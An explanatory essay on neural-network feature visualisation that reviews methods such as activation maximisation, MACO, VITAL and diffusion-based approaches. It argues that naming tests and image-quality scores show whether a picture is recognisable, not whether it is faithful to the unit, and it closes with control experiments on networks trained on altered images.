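# How to judge whether feature visualisations of neurons are faithful

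## What a feature visualisation is and what it would mean to trust one

Feature visualisation is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. It produces a synthetic image that strongly activates one chosen part of a trained network, such as a neuron, and researchers often present this image as a picture of what that part detects. Some of the images are repeating patterns of, for example, fox ears, while others look almost like photographs. People use them to label neurons, trace how a network reaches a decision and look for faults. These uses all assume that the image correctly shows what the neuron detects, but an image can look convincing even when it doesn't.

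### Units, activations and the search for an input

An image network passes the colour values of an image's pixels through a series of layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of outputs from the layer before it, usually followed by a simple nonlinear step such as replacing negative values with zero. Training sets the weights. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in the image, and the resulting map of outputs is a channel. Here, a *unit* is either a single neuron or a channel with its output averaged over positions, and its *activation* is the number it outputs for a given image. The final layer of a classifier has one unit per class ("candle", "lawn mower"), so those units come with a label. Units in the intermediate layers have no labels, so a picture would be most useful there.

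Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed to find the picture by search. They kept the trained weights fixed, treated the image as the thing to adjust, and looked for the image with the highest activation. They named this *activation maximisation*. It starts from random pixels. Backpropagation, the calculation that training uses to work out how each weight should change, here gives the rate at which the activation would rise if a given pixel grew slightly brighter. The procedure moves every pixel a small step in the direction that helps, and repeats until the activation stops rising. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write the step as

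$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is the image, $a(x)$ the unit's activation and $\eta$ the size of the step.

The search needs a limit, because otherwise it could raise many activations indefinitely just by making the image more intense. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after each step to the average norm (overall size) of the images in the dataset. In the first layer, a unit's activation depends on a weighted sum $w \cdot x$, and the image of fixed norm that maximises it is proportional to $w$. The picture therefore shows the unit's weights and can be trusted. This isn't guaranteed for deeper units, because several nonlinear steps lie between their activation and the pixels.

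Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the method to large image classifiers and swapped the fixed norm for a penalty: they maximised a class's score minus $\lambda$ times the squared norm of the image. They used the score from before the final step that turns scores into probabilities, because a search can raise one class's probability by pushing the other classes' scores down. Their objective is a case of a general one:

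$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; a(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

The penalty $R$ is large for images we want to exclude, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the activation. Much of the later work either improves the choice of $R$ or restricts $x$ so that no $R$ is needed.

In 2009, Erhan and colleagues used small networks trained on handwritten digits or on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They tried nine random starting points per unit and found that most led to roughly the same pattern. A unit seemed to have one dominant peak, and showing that peak seemed a good way to describe what the unit does. Larger networks gave less consistent results. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, studied GoogLeNet, a 22-layer classifier, and obtained visibly different images for the same channel once they added a term that rewards a set of images for differing from each other.

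### Why the plain optimum is usually noise

Without a penalty, the search on a large classifier usually produces an image of speckle and fine, repetitive patterns. The unit responds strongly to this image even though it doesn't depict anything recognisable.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated mostly unrecognisable images that a network classified with 99.99% confidence. The network was AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on the 1.3 million photographs of the ImageNet collection, and they made each image by following the gradient of one class's probability. Adding a penalty made the images easier to recognise and lowered the confidence slightly. They also found such images without gradients, using an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates images at random and keeps whichever scores highest. Starting from pixel noise, the algorithm ran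 for 20,000 generations and found images that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes, though the median confidence over all classes was only 21.59%. When the algorithm evolved regular, patterned images, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

The group had hoped for recognisable images rather than these "fooling" ones, though some of them still show features of their class. The one for "baseball" has red stitching on a white ground, and the one for "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of the animal. An image needed only enough detail to distinguish its class from the other 999, and the rest of the object could be missing. Training a new network to put such images in a class of their own cut the median confidence of newly generated ones from 88.1% to 11.7% on ImageNet, but on handwritten digits fifteen rounds of this made no difference.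 The underlying problem has persisted since AlexNet. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a paper on directions in a network's activations that stand for concepts, still finds that naive optimisation often yields high-frequency artefacts like those in adversarial examples, which are images altered imperceptibly to make a network misclassify them.

Part of the explanation is that a classifier only has to divide up the space of possible images. Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis was that the region it assigns to a class may be far larger than the part real photographs occupy, and nothing steers a search for high activation towards that part. Olah and colleagues trace some of the noise to strided convolutions and pooling, which skip or merge neighbouring positions as an image passes through the network and leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They say they do not fully understand the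 effect. Zhu and Cangelosi point to the mismatch between natural images, which consist mainly of gradual changes in brightness, and networks, which are sensitive to faint and very fine ones.

High activation alone does not make a picture informative. Every usable method therefore adds a *prior*, meaning any constraint that pushes the synthetic image towards looking natural. The resulting picture reflects both the unit and the prior, and one cannot separate their contributions by looking at it.

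### How the main methods add a prior

Olah and colleagues order the possible priors by strength, from no prior, where the search returns noise, to a search that can choose only among real images in a dataset. A stronger prior makes the images more realistic but leaves more room for content unrelated to what activates the unit.

The oldest priors are hand-written penalties. A penalty on the squared norm discourages extreme pixel values. A penalty on total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, suppresses speckle but also edges. Another approach is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before every step, so that only patterns which survive small movements build up. Olah and colleagues combined such transformations with a change of coordinates. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, which the Fourier transform recovers, and they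 adjusted these waves instead of the pixels, after scaling the frequencies to carry equal energy. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) writes the image as $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z \odot w)$, where $z$ holds the adjustable coefficients, $w$ boosts the low frequencies and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the result back into pixels. Broad shapes then form faster than fine ones, so a search of limited length (2,560 steps in 2017) ends at a different image, although every image remains possible. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior. It worked well on GoogLeNet, but Fel and colleagues report that high frequencies still come through on newer architectures.

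A *learned prior* hands the job to a second network. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator $G$ that takes a list of numbers, the code $y$, and outputs an image. The generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of one layer of CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet, while a further network tried to tell its output from real photographs. To visualise unit $h$, the group searched over codes:

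$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; \Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert$$

$\Phi_h$ is the activation of the unit, and $\lambda$ was 0.005. The gradient runs from the unit back through the image and the generator to the code, and both networks stay fixed. The group also clipped each entry of the code to a range based on the codes of real photographs. The search can therefore only return images that the generator can produce, which makes them look realistic but might also be a reason to doubt them. The other settings also call for scepticism, because the group chose $\lambda$, the number of steps and the step size that gave the best images, and found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its unit and how recognisable it was.

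Fel and colleagues wanted realism without a generator. Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), describes each wave in the Fourier sum by its magnitude, which is its strength, and its phase, which determines where its crests fall. Experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO therefore fixes the magnitudes $r$ at their average over a set of natural images such as ImageNet and optimises only the phases $\varphi$:

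$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\!\left[\,a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\right], \qquad x^* = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi^*})$$

The average runs over random transformations $\tau$, here only cropping and added noise. Fixing the magnitudes halves the number of quantities to optimise, removes $\lambda$, and prevents the search from concentrating energy in the high frequencies. MACO guarantees a natural balance of coarse and fine detail. Fel and colleagues overstate the constraint when they describe it as keeping the pictures in the space of natural images, because random phases satisfy it just as well and give cloudy texture. MACO also produces a transparency map that fades out the areas the optimisation barely changed, so part of the picture's clarity comes from hiding those areas.

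*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes a synthetic image match the activations of real images instead of maximising the unit's activation. The reference images are random images of the class for a class unit, or the most strongly activating patches of training images for a hidden unit. The method records how the activations in each channel of some earlier layers are distributed on these references, then adjusts the synthetic image until its distributions match. To compare two distributions, it sorts both sets of activations, pairs them by rank and takes the mean squared difference, which has a usable gradient. Matching discourages repetition, because a picture full of dog ears would produce too many high activations in an ear channel. It would also reproduce background features of the references, so VITAL can weight each activation by its relevance to the target unit, which it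 computes by tracing the unit's activation back through the network. The loss also includes small penalties on total variation and norm. For a class unit without relevance weighting, the loss doesn't include the unit's own activation, so the picture depends on photographs of the class and on the layers below the unit. Such a picture may well show how those layers represent the class, but it is only indirect evidence about the unit.

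None of these approaches has replaced the others. *SALVE* (2025) uses norm and total-variation penalties with random transformations, while *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies activation maximisation to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It adds several regularisers and starts the search from an image already steered towards the feature.

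### Why synthesise when real images exist

Because priors contribute so much to a feature visualisation, one might prefer to run a dataset through the network and show the *natural exemplars*, the real images that activate the unit most. Erhan and colleagues noted in 2009 that it is difficult to decide how many exemplars to keep and to work out what they have in common. Nguyen and colleagues added in 2016 that one may not know what data the network was trained on, and that even a large dataset may lack the most informative image.

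Their main reason is that a synthesised image can help show what causes a unit to respond. Suppose a unit responds strongly to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass. We can't tell from the photograph whether the grass contributes to the response. If an image synthesised from scratch to activate the unit also contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to that context. Their synthesised image of a lawn mower did contain grass. Olah and colleagues likewise argue more generally that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely tends to accompany the cause.

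The argument is good, but it depends on the grass having come from the unit. The 2016 generator learned from ImageNet photographs. If lawn mowers in those photographs mostly stand on grass, the generator could add grass around a mower whether or not the grass raises the activation. A total-variation penalty carries no information about grass, so the same green patch in a picture made with hand-designed penalties would be stronger evidence that the unit responds to grass. VITAL has a similar problem. Görgün and colleagues observe that grass may appear in many of the reference images for a unit that detects a bird's beak, and the relevance weighting is meant to remove it. As a prior gets closer to real photographs, synthesis loses some of its supposed advantage over them.

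Natural exemplars also do some things better. They show variety without special effort, and they can include images that activate the unit moderately or hardly at all, whereas optimisation normally returns a single extreme case.

### What "faithful" has to cover

A visualisation is *recognisable* if people, or another model, can say what it shows. It is *faithful* if what it shows is what drives the unit on the inputs it normally receives. Naming tests, ratings and automatic scores of visual quality measure recognisability. This matters because people cannot reason from a picture they cannot read, but a generator that drew a good-looking candle for every unit would do well on many of these measures. Faithfulness involves more than one property. A person who trusts a picture is usually relying on claims about origin, prediction and coverage. Some of these claims can hold when others fail,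 and they need different evidence.

The claim about origin is that a visualisation's content comes from the unit and not from the prior. Some papers use "faithful" to mean only this. Fel and colleagues, for example, call methods with hand-designed priors faithful because the result depends only on the model under study. To test the claim, an experimenter needs a network whose learned features are already known. For instance, visualisations of units in a network trained on scrambled photographs should look scrambled, however strongly the prior favours whole objects. Using the same learned prior on networks with different training data or a different architecture is a related but weaker check, because a poor picture might be the fault of the prior or of the search. Passing such tests is not enough. Everything in a fooling image made with no prior comes from the network, so the image satisfies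 the claim about origin, but it is useless to somebody who wants to know what the unit does with photographs.

That person needs to be able to predict from the picture which ordinary images will activate the unit. Olah and colleagues give an example from GoogLeNet in which such a prediction would have failed. The simple visualisation of one channel shows eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. Further visualisations, some without eyes, suggest that it responds to fur texture. The exemplars broadly agree, and they include a spoon whose texture and colour resemble dog fur, which someone relying on the first picture would not have predicted. The direct test is to show people the visualisation and ask them to choose which of two natural images activates the unit more, or to predict how hiding part of an image changes the activation. An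 indirect test compares how the network processes the synthetic picture with how it processes natural images. If the two reach the unit by largely different routes through the earlier layers, there is little reason to infer how the unit responds to one from how it responds to the other.

The most demanding of these claims is coverage, which means that the picture shows everything the unit responds to. Another GoogLeNet channel in the 2017 work responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Such a unit is *polysemantic*, meaning it responds strongly to several unrelated things. A picture of a cat's face could come entirely from this unit and help people predict its response to cats, but it would not tell them about cars. One later response, used in *SALVE*, is to visualise features that a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, extracts from a layer's activations, in the hope that each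 feature stands for one thing. For ordinary units, one can synthesise several pictures with a term that rewards difference, although Olah and colleagues warn that this can introduce unrelated details such as eyes. One can also compare the pictures with natural images from the unit's whole range of activations. Both checks can reveal a gap in coverage, but neither can prove that there is none, and the mathematical results on activation maximisation raise the question of whether knowing a unit's maximum could ever be enough to determine coverage.

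## Naming tests, ratings and automatic scores of visual quality

Most papers that propose a new visualisation method judge it largely by how its pictures look. They print examples, ask people to rate or name them, and report automatic scores of image quality. This evidence is fairly easy to collect and bears directly on whether a picture is recognisable. Treating it as evidence of faithfulness requires a further argument, which often fails.

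### Ratings and free naming

Tests with people vary in how much help participants get. Görgün and colleagues ran three versions of such a test with 58 volunteers to compare earlier methods with VITAL, which matches the activations of real images.

In the easiest version, participants read the name of an ImageNet class and scored each method's picture from 1 to 5 for how well it reflected the name. The study used ten random classes, which is better practice than hand-picking units that make a method look good. But a high score here means little, because participants already know what to look for. Someone who has just read "tabby cat" can easily accept a blob of striped fur as one.

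The class name can also be the wrong standard. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) examined the five features that matter most when one ResNet50 classifier recognises a dog sled, and none includes a sled. A faithful picture of that class unit might well have no sled in it, and people rating it against the words "dog sled" would give it a lower score.

A harder version replaces the name with natural exemplars. VITAL's participants saw the image crops that most strongly activate a hidden unit and rated how well each method's picture matched them, again for ten cases. Participants have no word to hint at the answer, and they compare each picture with images that do activate the unit. A good match is therefore modest evidence of faithfulness as well as recognisability, provided the method never used the exemplars. This holds for MACO, the only competitor in this task, but much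 less for VITAL, which builds its picture of a hidden unit from strongly activating crops.

A single score for "match", such as a rating on a five-point scale, can also hide differences between kinds of likeness. Carnemolla and colleagues asked 100 people to compare synthetic pictures with heatmaps of the areas a classifier attends to in natural images, and to say whether any similarity was in shape, texture and colour or in meaning and context. DEXTER did better on meaning and context, while an earlier method, DiffExplainer, did better on shape, texture and colour.

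Free naming gives participants the least help. In VITAL's test, participants typed a word or short description for each of nine pictures without seeing a label. Each person chose one of three question sets, which showed the same classes drawn by different methods. For espresso, one set used VITAL's picture, another used MACO's, and the third used one from DeepInversion, a 2020 method that raises a class's score while also using statistics of the network's features. Nobody saw the same class twice, so one method's picture could not give away the answer to another's. The researchers then used a text encoder to turn each answer and the true class name into vectors, and measured how similar the vectors were.

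VITAL did best in all three versions. On the two rating tasks, Görgün and colleagues report roughly ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 for VITAL as for the other methods. In free naming, about 95% of the answers had a similarity of around 0.5 or higher for VITAL, but only 0.25 or higher for the other methods. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher.

The free-naming result is the strongest of these, because a participant who writes "coffee" can only have got it from the picture. But the similarity scale is harder to interpret than a percentage of correct answers, since a wrong but related word earns partial credit and it isn't obvious what score guessing would produce. The averages also hide failures. People found VITAL's vacuum cleaner and ambulance hard to interpret on ResNet50. Görgün and colleagues say that the scorpion and the water snake are not clearly represented at all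 on ViT-L-32, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

Scoring free naming requires a correct answer, which hidden units don't have. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead measured agreement between descriptions. They used 100 random features that an auxiliary network had extracted from one layer of DINOv3, a large image model. Four people and two AI models saw four pictures for each feature and method, without knowing which method had made them. These raters described what the four pictures had in common and scored how clear it was from 1 to 4. The human raters gave the group's own method, EnergyDPS, an average of 2.92, compared with 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. Descriptions of EnergyDPS's pictures also varied least, though only slightly less than those of DiffExplainer's (a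 variance of 0.251 against 0.264).

Agreement among raters doesn't show that a visualisation is correct, because six raters can agree about what an image generator has drawn whether or not the feature responds to it. The AI raters were also not a safe substitute for people, since Gemini gave MACO 2.57 and DiffExplainer 1.90, while people rated the two almost equally.

### What the automatic scores measure

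Studies with people are slow, so papers usually report automatic scores as well. The simplest is *accuracy*, the share of pictures for which the network being visualised ranks the intended class first. A method can fail this check even if it maximises the intended class's score, because other classes' scores can rise at the same time. ResNet50 classified MACO's picture for "Maltese dog" as a silky terrier, with coral reef in second place. Accuracy also doesn't measure how a picture looks, so the fooling images of 2014 would score perfectly.

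The *Fréchet Inception distance*, or FID, compares a set of synthetic pictures with a set of real images. A trained network, usually one called Inception, turns every image into a list of activations. *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems* (2026) gives the definition as

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

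where $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of the activations on real images, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the same quantities for the generated ones. The first term grows when the average activations differ. The second, in which $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix, grows when the activations spread out or vary together differently. A lower FID is better. It describes whole sets, so it can't tell us whether any particular picture is good, and its value depends on the network that supplies the activations.

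Fel and colleagues also introduced a score for single pictures, called *plausibility*. It is the distance between a picture's activations in a network's intermediate layers and those of the nearest real image of the same class. Again, lower is better. In 2023 they computed both scores on 500 class visualisations for each of two vision transformers (FlexiViT and ViT) and one convolutional network (ResNetV2). They compared MACO with Olah and colleagues' Fourier method and with a method that optimises the pixels directly.

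| Method | FlexiViT: plausibility / FID | ViT: plausibility / FID | ResNetV2: plausibility / FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1473 / 230.7 | 1097 / 241.7 | 1248 / 312.7 |
| Fourier | 1815 / 250.3 | 1817 / 257.8 | 1837 / 318.2 |
| Pixels | 1866 / 247.1 | 1920 / 268.6 | 1933 / 346.4 |

MACO has the best value in every column, but the size of its advantage depends on the score. On ResNetV2, its plausibility distance is 32% lower than the Fourier method's, while its FID is less than 2% lower. On FlexiViT, a different method comes second on each of the two scores. Fel and colleagues warn that no single score is sufficient and add a third, the accuracy of other classifiers on the same pictures.

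*Zero-shot classification* also uses a model that played no part in making the picture. Görgün and colleagues used CLIP, a network that turns images and text into vectors in a shared space, with a picture close to its description. They put each class name into 80 phrases such as "a photo of a candle" and averaged the phrases' vectors. They then assigned each picture to the class whose average vector was closest in direction to the picture's own. With 1,000 classes, random guessing would be correct 0.1% of the time.

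Naming by CLIP is a rough substitute for naming by people. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) distinguishes the two and treats recognition by people as the stronger requirement. People can recognise its synthetic images for many concepts, but not reliably. CLIP's accuracy can also fall when pictures become easier to read. Görgün and colleagues found MACO's pictures easier to read at 1,024 pixels across than at 224, yet on ResNet50 the larger pictures lowered CLIP's accuracy from 12.9% to 1.6%.

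All these scores need a class, so they don't apply to hidden units. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues measured how strongly the pictures activate the unit, compared with its 50 strongest natural exemplars. They report the area under a curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic picture activates the unit more than a randomly chosen exemplar does. Across 90 units of ResNet50, VITAL scored 0.56, the Fourier method 0.31 and MACO 0.26. MACO's pictures usually activated the unit less than its best natural exemplars did, even though MACO optimises for high activation. This score measures the unit's own response, which the scores of visual quality don't. A picture that barely activates a unit is poor evidence about what drives it, though one that activates it strongly might still be a fooling image.

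### Where the scores disagree

In VITAL's comparison, these scores don't rank methods in even roughly the same order, which suggests that they don't all measure one underlying quality. The table gives the results for two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For the real photographs, Görgün and colleagues used only those the network had classified correctly.

| Network | Pictures | Accuracy (%) | FID, network's own features | FID, ResNet50 features | CLIP (%) |
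|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Real photographs | – | – | – | 69.1 |
| ResNet50 | DeepInversion | 100.0 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 29.9 |
| ResNet50 | VITAL | 99.9 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 66.6 |
| ResNet50 | MACO | 29.4 | 360.7 | 360.7 | 12.9 |
| DenseNet121 | Real photographs | – | – | – | 70.6 |
| DenseNet121 | DeepInversion | 100.0 | 0.20 | 93.3 | 10.0 |
| DenseNet121 | VITAL | 99.9 | 0.27 | 79.4 | 58.7 |
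| DenseNet121 | MACO | 9.2 | 1.80 | 418.6 | 9.3 |

On DenseNet121, DeepInversion has perfect accuracy and the best FID by the network's own features, 0.20, so those two scores alone would favour it. But CLIP recognises just 10.0% of its pictures, barely more than for MACO, whose accuracy is 9.2%. VITAL is slightly behind DeepInversion on accuracy and FID, but CLIP recognises 58.7% of its pictures.

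DeepInversion's high scores come from the network it optimises against. It raises the class score directly, so 100% accuracy shows only that the search succeeded. It also uses statistics of the network's features, which helps its FID because FID compares feature statistics too. CLIP, which took no part in the search, assigns only 10% of the pictures to their intended class. That is still a hundred times the rate of guessing, so the pictures are not pure noise.

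The FID ranking depends on which network supplies the features. With ResNet50's features in place of DenseNet121's own, VITAL moves ahead, with 79.4 against 93.3. According to the paper's text, the main results use ResNet50's features, but the figures match those listed in its extended table for the visualised network's own features. The choice also affects the scale, so an FID of 0.27 on DenseNet121 can't be compared with 58.8 on ResNet50.

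On ResNet50, CLIP recognises 66.6% of VITAL's pictures and 69.1% of the real photographs. On ViT-L-16, a vision transformer, VITAL's pictures score higher than the photographs, at 68.2% against 64.8%. Synthetic pictures can hardly be more real than photographs, so the score must reward something else, probably how typical a picture is of its class. A photograph may show a candle half hidden on a crowded table, while VITAL averages across 50 photographs of candles and is unlikely to reproduce an unusual one. A score close to that of photographs therefore doesn't show that the pictures are nearly as good.

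Settings unrelated to the unit can change a score as much as a change of method. When DeepInversion optimises pictures for ResNet50 in batches of 64, CLIP recognises 29.9% of them, but when it optimises them one at a time, CLIP recognises only 4.7%. Accuracy is 100% in both cases. When Görgün and colleagues increased VITAL's reference images from 5 to 50 per class, CLIP's accuracy rose from 57.6% to 66.6% but FID got worse, from 40.3 to 58.8. Whether the extra images helped depends on which score matters.

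### Why good looks do not establish faithfulness

Even the best of these measures, perhaps free naming by people, would establish only which pictures are recognisable, and not whether the recognisable content is what drives the unit, for several reasons.

Nguyen and colleagues chose their settings in 2016 by how the results looked, so some of the quality of the published pictures reflects the group's taste. They also mention in passing that they found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly it activated the unit, so recognisability isn't a reliable proxy even for activation. High activation wouldn't prove that a picture is faithful, but if pictures looked good mainly because they closely matched the unit, one would expect at least some relationship between recognisability and activation.

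Fel and colleagues left methods with learned priors out of their 2023 benchmark because the prior forces the pictures to resemble natural images, so these methods would "inevitably" get better FID and plausibility scores. We therefore can't learn much about the unit from those scores.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026) puts this in terms of probability, for a neighbouring problem: reconstructing what a person saw from their brain activity. It cites work by Shirakawa and colleagues, who traced the realism of recent reconstructions mainly to the image generator and to sorting brain activity into familiar categories. Let $T$ be the claim that a reconstruction really carries information from the brain activity in question, and $C$ the observation that it looks realistic. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

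$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(C \mid T)}{\Pr(C \mid \neg T)}$$

A strong generator usually produces realistic images whether or not the visualisation is faithful. If, for illustration, the probability of a realistic image is 0.95 when the visualisation is faithful and 0.90 when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06. Seeing a realistic image would then raise someone's confidence that the visualisation is faithful from 50% to about 51%.

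The same reasoning applies to pictures of units. A total-variation penalty is a weak prior, so a recognisable candle is unlikely to appear under it unless the network supplies the candle. The denominator of the ratio is therefore much lower, and even a rough candle can be better evidence than a beautiful one made with a strong prior.

Carnemolla and colleagues measured how much a generator can do alone. Their method, DEXTER, searches for a prompt that makes Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, produce pictures that strongly activate a chosen unit. In one experiment they compared these optimised prompts with a prompt containing only the class name, making 100 pictures for each of 30 classes. In half of the classes the annotated features were part of the object, and in the other half they were incidental, such as the background.

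For classes with object features, an average of 86.4 out of 100 pictures made from the class name alone activated the target class, compared with 87.9 for the optimised prompt. The class-name pictures contain no information about the classifier, because nobody used it to make them, yet they look realistic, show the right object and activate the right unit. They would do well on every test described so far. For classes with incidental features, the averages were 43.1 for the class name and 63.0 for the optimised prompt. This difference shows that optimisation did draw some information from the classifier, and it is better evidence for DEXTER than its high image-quality score (0.94 out of 1, against 0.89 for DiffExplainer).

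Newer diffusion methods let the unit act on the image without going through words. At each step of removing noise, EnergyDPS, the method of Zhou and colleagues, estimates the finished image, calculates how the feature's activation on that estimate would change, and nudges the image in the direction that raises it. It aims to draw images from the distribution

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

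where $p(x)$ is the probability of image $x$ under the diffusion model, $s(x)$ is the feature's activation and $\beta$ sets the strength of the guidance. If $\beta$ is zero, the method produces ordinary images that look as natural as the generator can make them and have nothing to do with the feature. A test of realism alone would happily accept them.

Zhou and colleagues guard against this by tuning each method until its pictures activate the feature about as strongly as its top four natural exemplars do, before comparing quality. This is clearly better than comparing looks alone. They used two scores that estimate quality without reference images, and EnergyDPS came first on both. Its margin over DiffExplainer was large on one (0.58 against 0.33) and negligible on the other (6.78 against 6.75), and MACO and DiffExplainer ranked in opposite orders on the two scores. Matching activation does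 not show which part of a picture causes the response. If a feature responds to a wing-like curve, the generator may complete it into a whole bird, and the raters will describe a bird.

In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao and Wang (2026) combine a diffusion model with a second kind of generator to make preferred images for brain regions as well as for units. They report that their method controls activation better and gives more realistic images than a recent competitor. The improvement in activation is more relevant to faithfulness than the improvement in realism, but it is also unclear here which part of the image is responsible for the activation.

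VITAL doesn't use an image generator, but its evaluation is partly circular because FID measures the same kind of resemblance to real photographs that the method optimises. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is aligned with their objective. CLIP provides a more independent test because it is a different network, but it is also likely to classify a picture modelled on 50 photographs of candles as a candle.

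In one check, they added 20 images from other classes to VITAL's reference set for each class and made the pictures again. CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, and FID almost doubled, from 58.8 to 113.3. The network and the unit were unchanged, so the loss of quality came entirely from the references. ResNet50 still assigned 99.9% of the pictures to the right class. This suggests that the pictures kept the features ResNet50 relies on, but also that its accuracy doesn't reflect a change that clearly lowers CLIP's. VITAL doesn't depend on having the original training photographs, though. With references from the test set, CLIP still recognised 61.6% of the pictures.

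A more faithful picture may sometimes be harder to recognise. VITAL's picture for "agaric" shows a whole mushroom when made without relevance weighting. Adding the weighting removes the stem and leaves mainly the cap and the colour of the spores. If the relevance estimates are right, the whole mushroom is easier to name but includes a part that the network does not use. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between interpretability for people and faithfulness to the model.

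Fel and colleagues found a similar tension in 2023. On FlexiViT, removing MACO's random cropping and noise raised the average class score from 5.1 to 11.7 but worsened FID from 208 to 325. They also concede that a picture may need to differ from natural images to reveal something informative, such as a network's reliance on a spurious feature, and that their scores would penalise it. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that diffusion priors can favour natural-looking explanations and miss evidence that matters to the model but doesn't look natural. These cases are a problem for quality scores because finding unexpected features is one of the main reasons to visualise a network.

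### Why recognisability still matters

Recognisability still matters, because a picture that people can't recognise is of no use to them, even if it comes entirely from the unit. Nguyen and colleagues argued in 2016 that researchers should keep improving the pictures, though they accepted that there is no rigorous way to measure how interpretable a picture is to people.

The reply is right that if people can't name what a picture shows, or name completely different things, we can reject it as an explanation without further testing. The unit may still have learned something sensible, because the method may be at fault. In 2016 the learned generator drew the faces of people and animals badly, so a blurred face might only reflect that weakness.

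Pictures need not look like photographs. Görgün and colleagues compare some of VITAL's pictures to paintings by Manet, which are recognisable although nobody would mistake them for photographs. Zhou and colleagues likewise distinguish interpretability from realism. Free naming is therefore more relevant than FID or plausibility for a reader who wants to know whether a picture is usable.

The visual quality of the pictures can also give some information about a network if the prior stays fixed while the network changes. Nguyen and colleagues used one generator to visualise a network at successive stages of its training. The pictures were blurred at first and became clearer as accuracy improved over the first 200,000 training steps. They also trained one network on 10% of the ImageNet photographs and another on 25%. The pictures from these networks were recognisable but worse than those from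 a network trained on the full set. They used the same generator throughout, so it can't have caused the differences.

This worked for whole networks but not for individual units, because the classes that the network recognised least accurately still had clear, attractive pictures. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network had learned these classes but confused near-identical ones, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". That may be correct, but they couldn't have established it from the pictures alone. A general change in sharpness also doesn't show that a particular shape or colour in a picture came from the unit. To show that, an experimenter has to change what the network learns in a known way and check whether the pictures change to match.

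## Tests on networks whose learned features are known

Nobody can tell whether a feature visualisation of an ordinary network is right, because nobody knows independently what the unit has learned. An experimenter can get round this by choosing training data to change what the network learns, keeping the prior fixed, and checking whether the pictures change to match.

In such a test, we can only be as sure of the right answer as we are that the network learned the intended feature. Networks ignore much of what is in their training images, so a unit doesn't necessarily respond to a property that the images contain. A good design either forces the network to use the property or measures after training whether it does.

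### Three networks trained on altered images

In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues ran such a control on their own learned prior, a generator that reconstructs ImageNet photographs. They wanted to know how much of the coherent structure, natural colour and sharp texture in their pictures came from the units and how much came from the generator.

They trained three new networks with the CaffeNet architecture. Each network learned 2,000 classes, 1,000 of ordinary ImageNet images and 1,000 of altered ones. For one network, they cut every image in the altered classes into quarters and rejoined them in random order. For another, they reordered the colour channels from red-green-blue to blue-red-green, which gives objects unnatural colours. For the third, they applied a Gaussian blur with a radius of 3, which removes fine detail.

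The group then used the same generator to visualise output units from both halves of each network. The pictures for units trained on ordinary images often showed coherent objects with realistic colours and sharp edges. Those for units trained on shuffled images showed cut-up objects, and those for units trained on recoloured images showed the altered colours. The pictures for the blurred classes often lacked sharp textures, and their fine details looked washed out.

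The ordinary and altered units belong to the same network, take input from the same layer, and are visualised with the same generator. Differences between their pictures must therefore come from the units' own weights. Training also favoured responses to the alteration, because the network had to distinguish altered images from ordinary ones.

This rules out the simplest sceptical explanation, that the generator supplies structure, colour and sharpness regardless of what the unit has learned. If it did, the visualisations of the shuffled classes would also have shown whole objects. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the generator does not "exclusively" produce these properties, and the experiment supports about as much as that.

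They judged the match by eye and tested only output units. The properties were also coarse. Shuffling, blurring and recolouring all change the whole picture, whereas the doubtful grass around the lawn mower is one element in one part of it. A generator could reproduce blur for units that respond to it and still put grass under every mower, whether or not the mower unit responds to grass.

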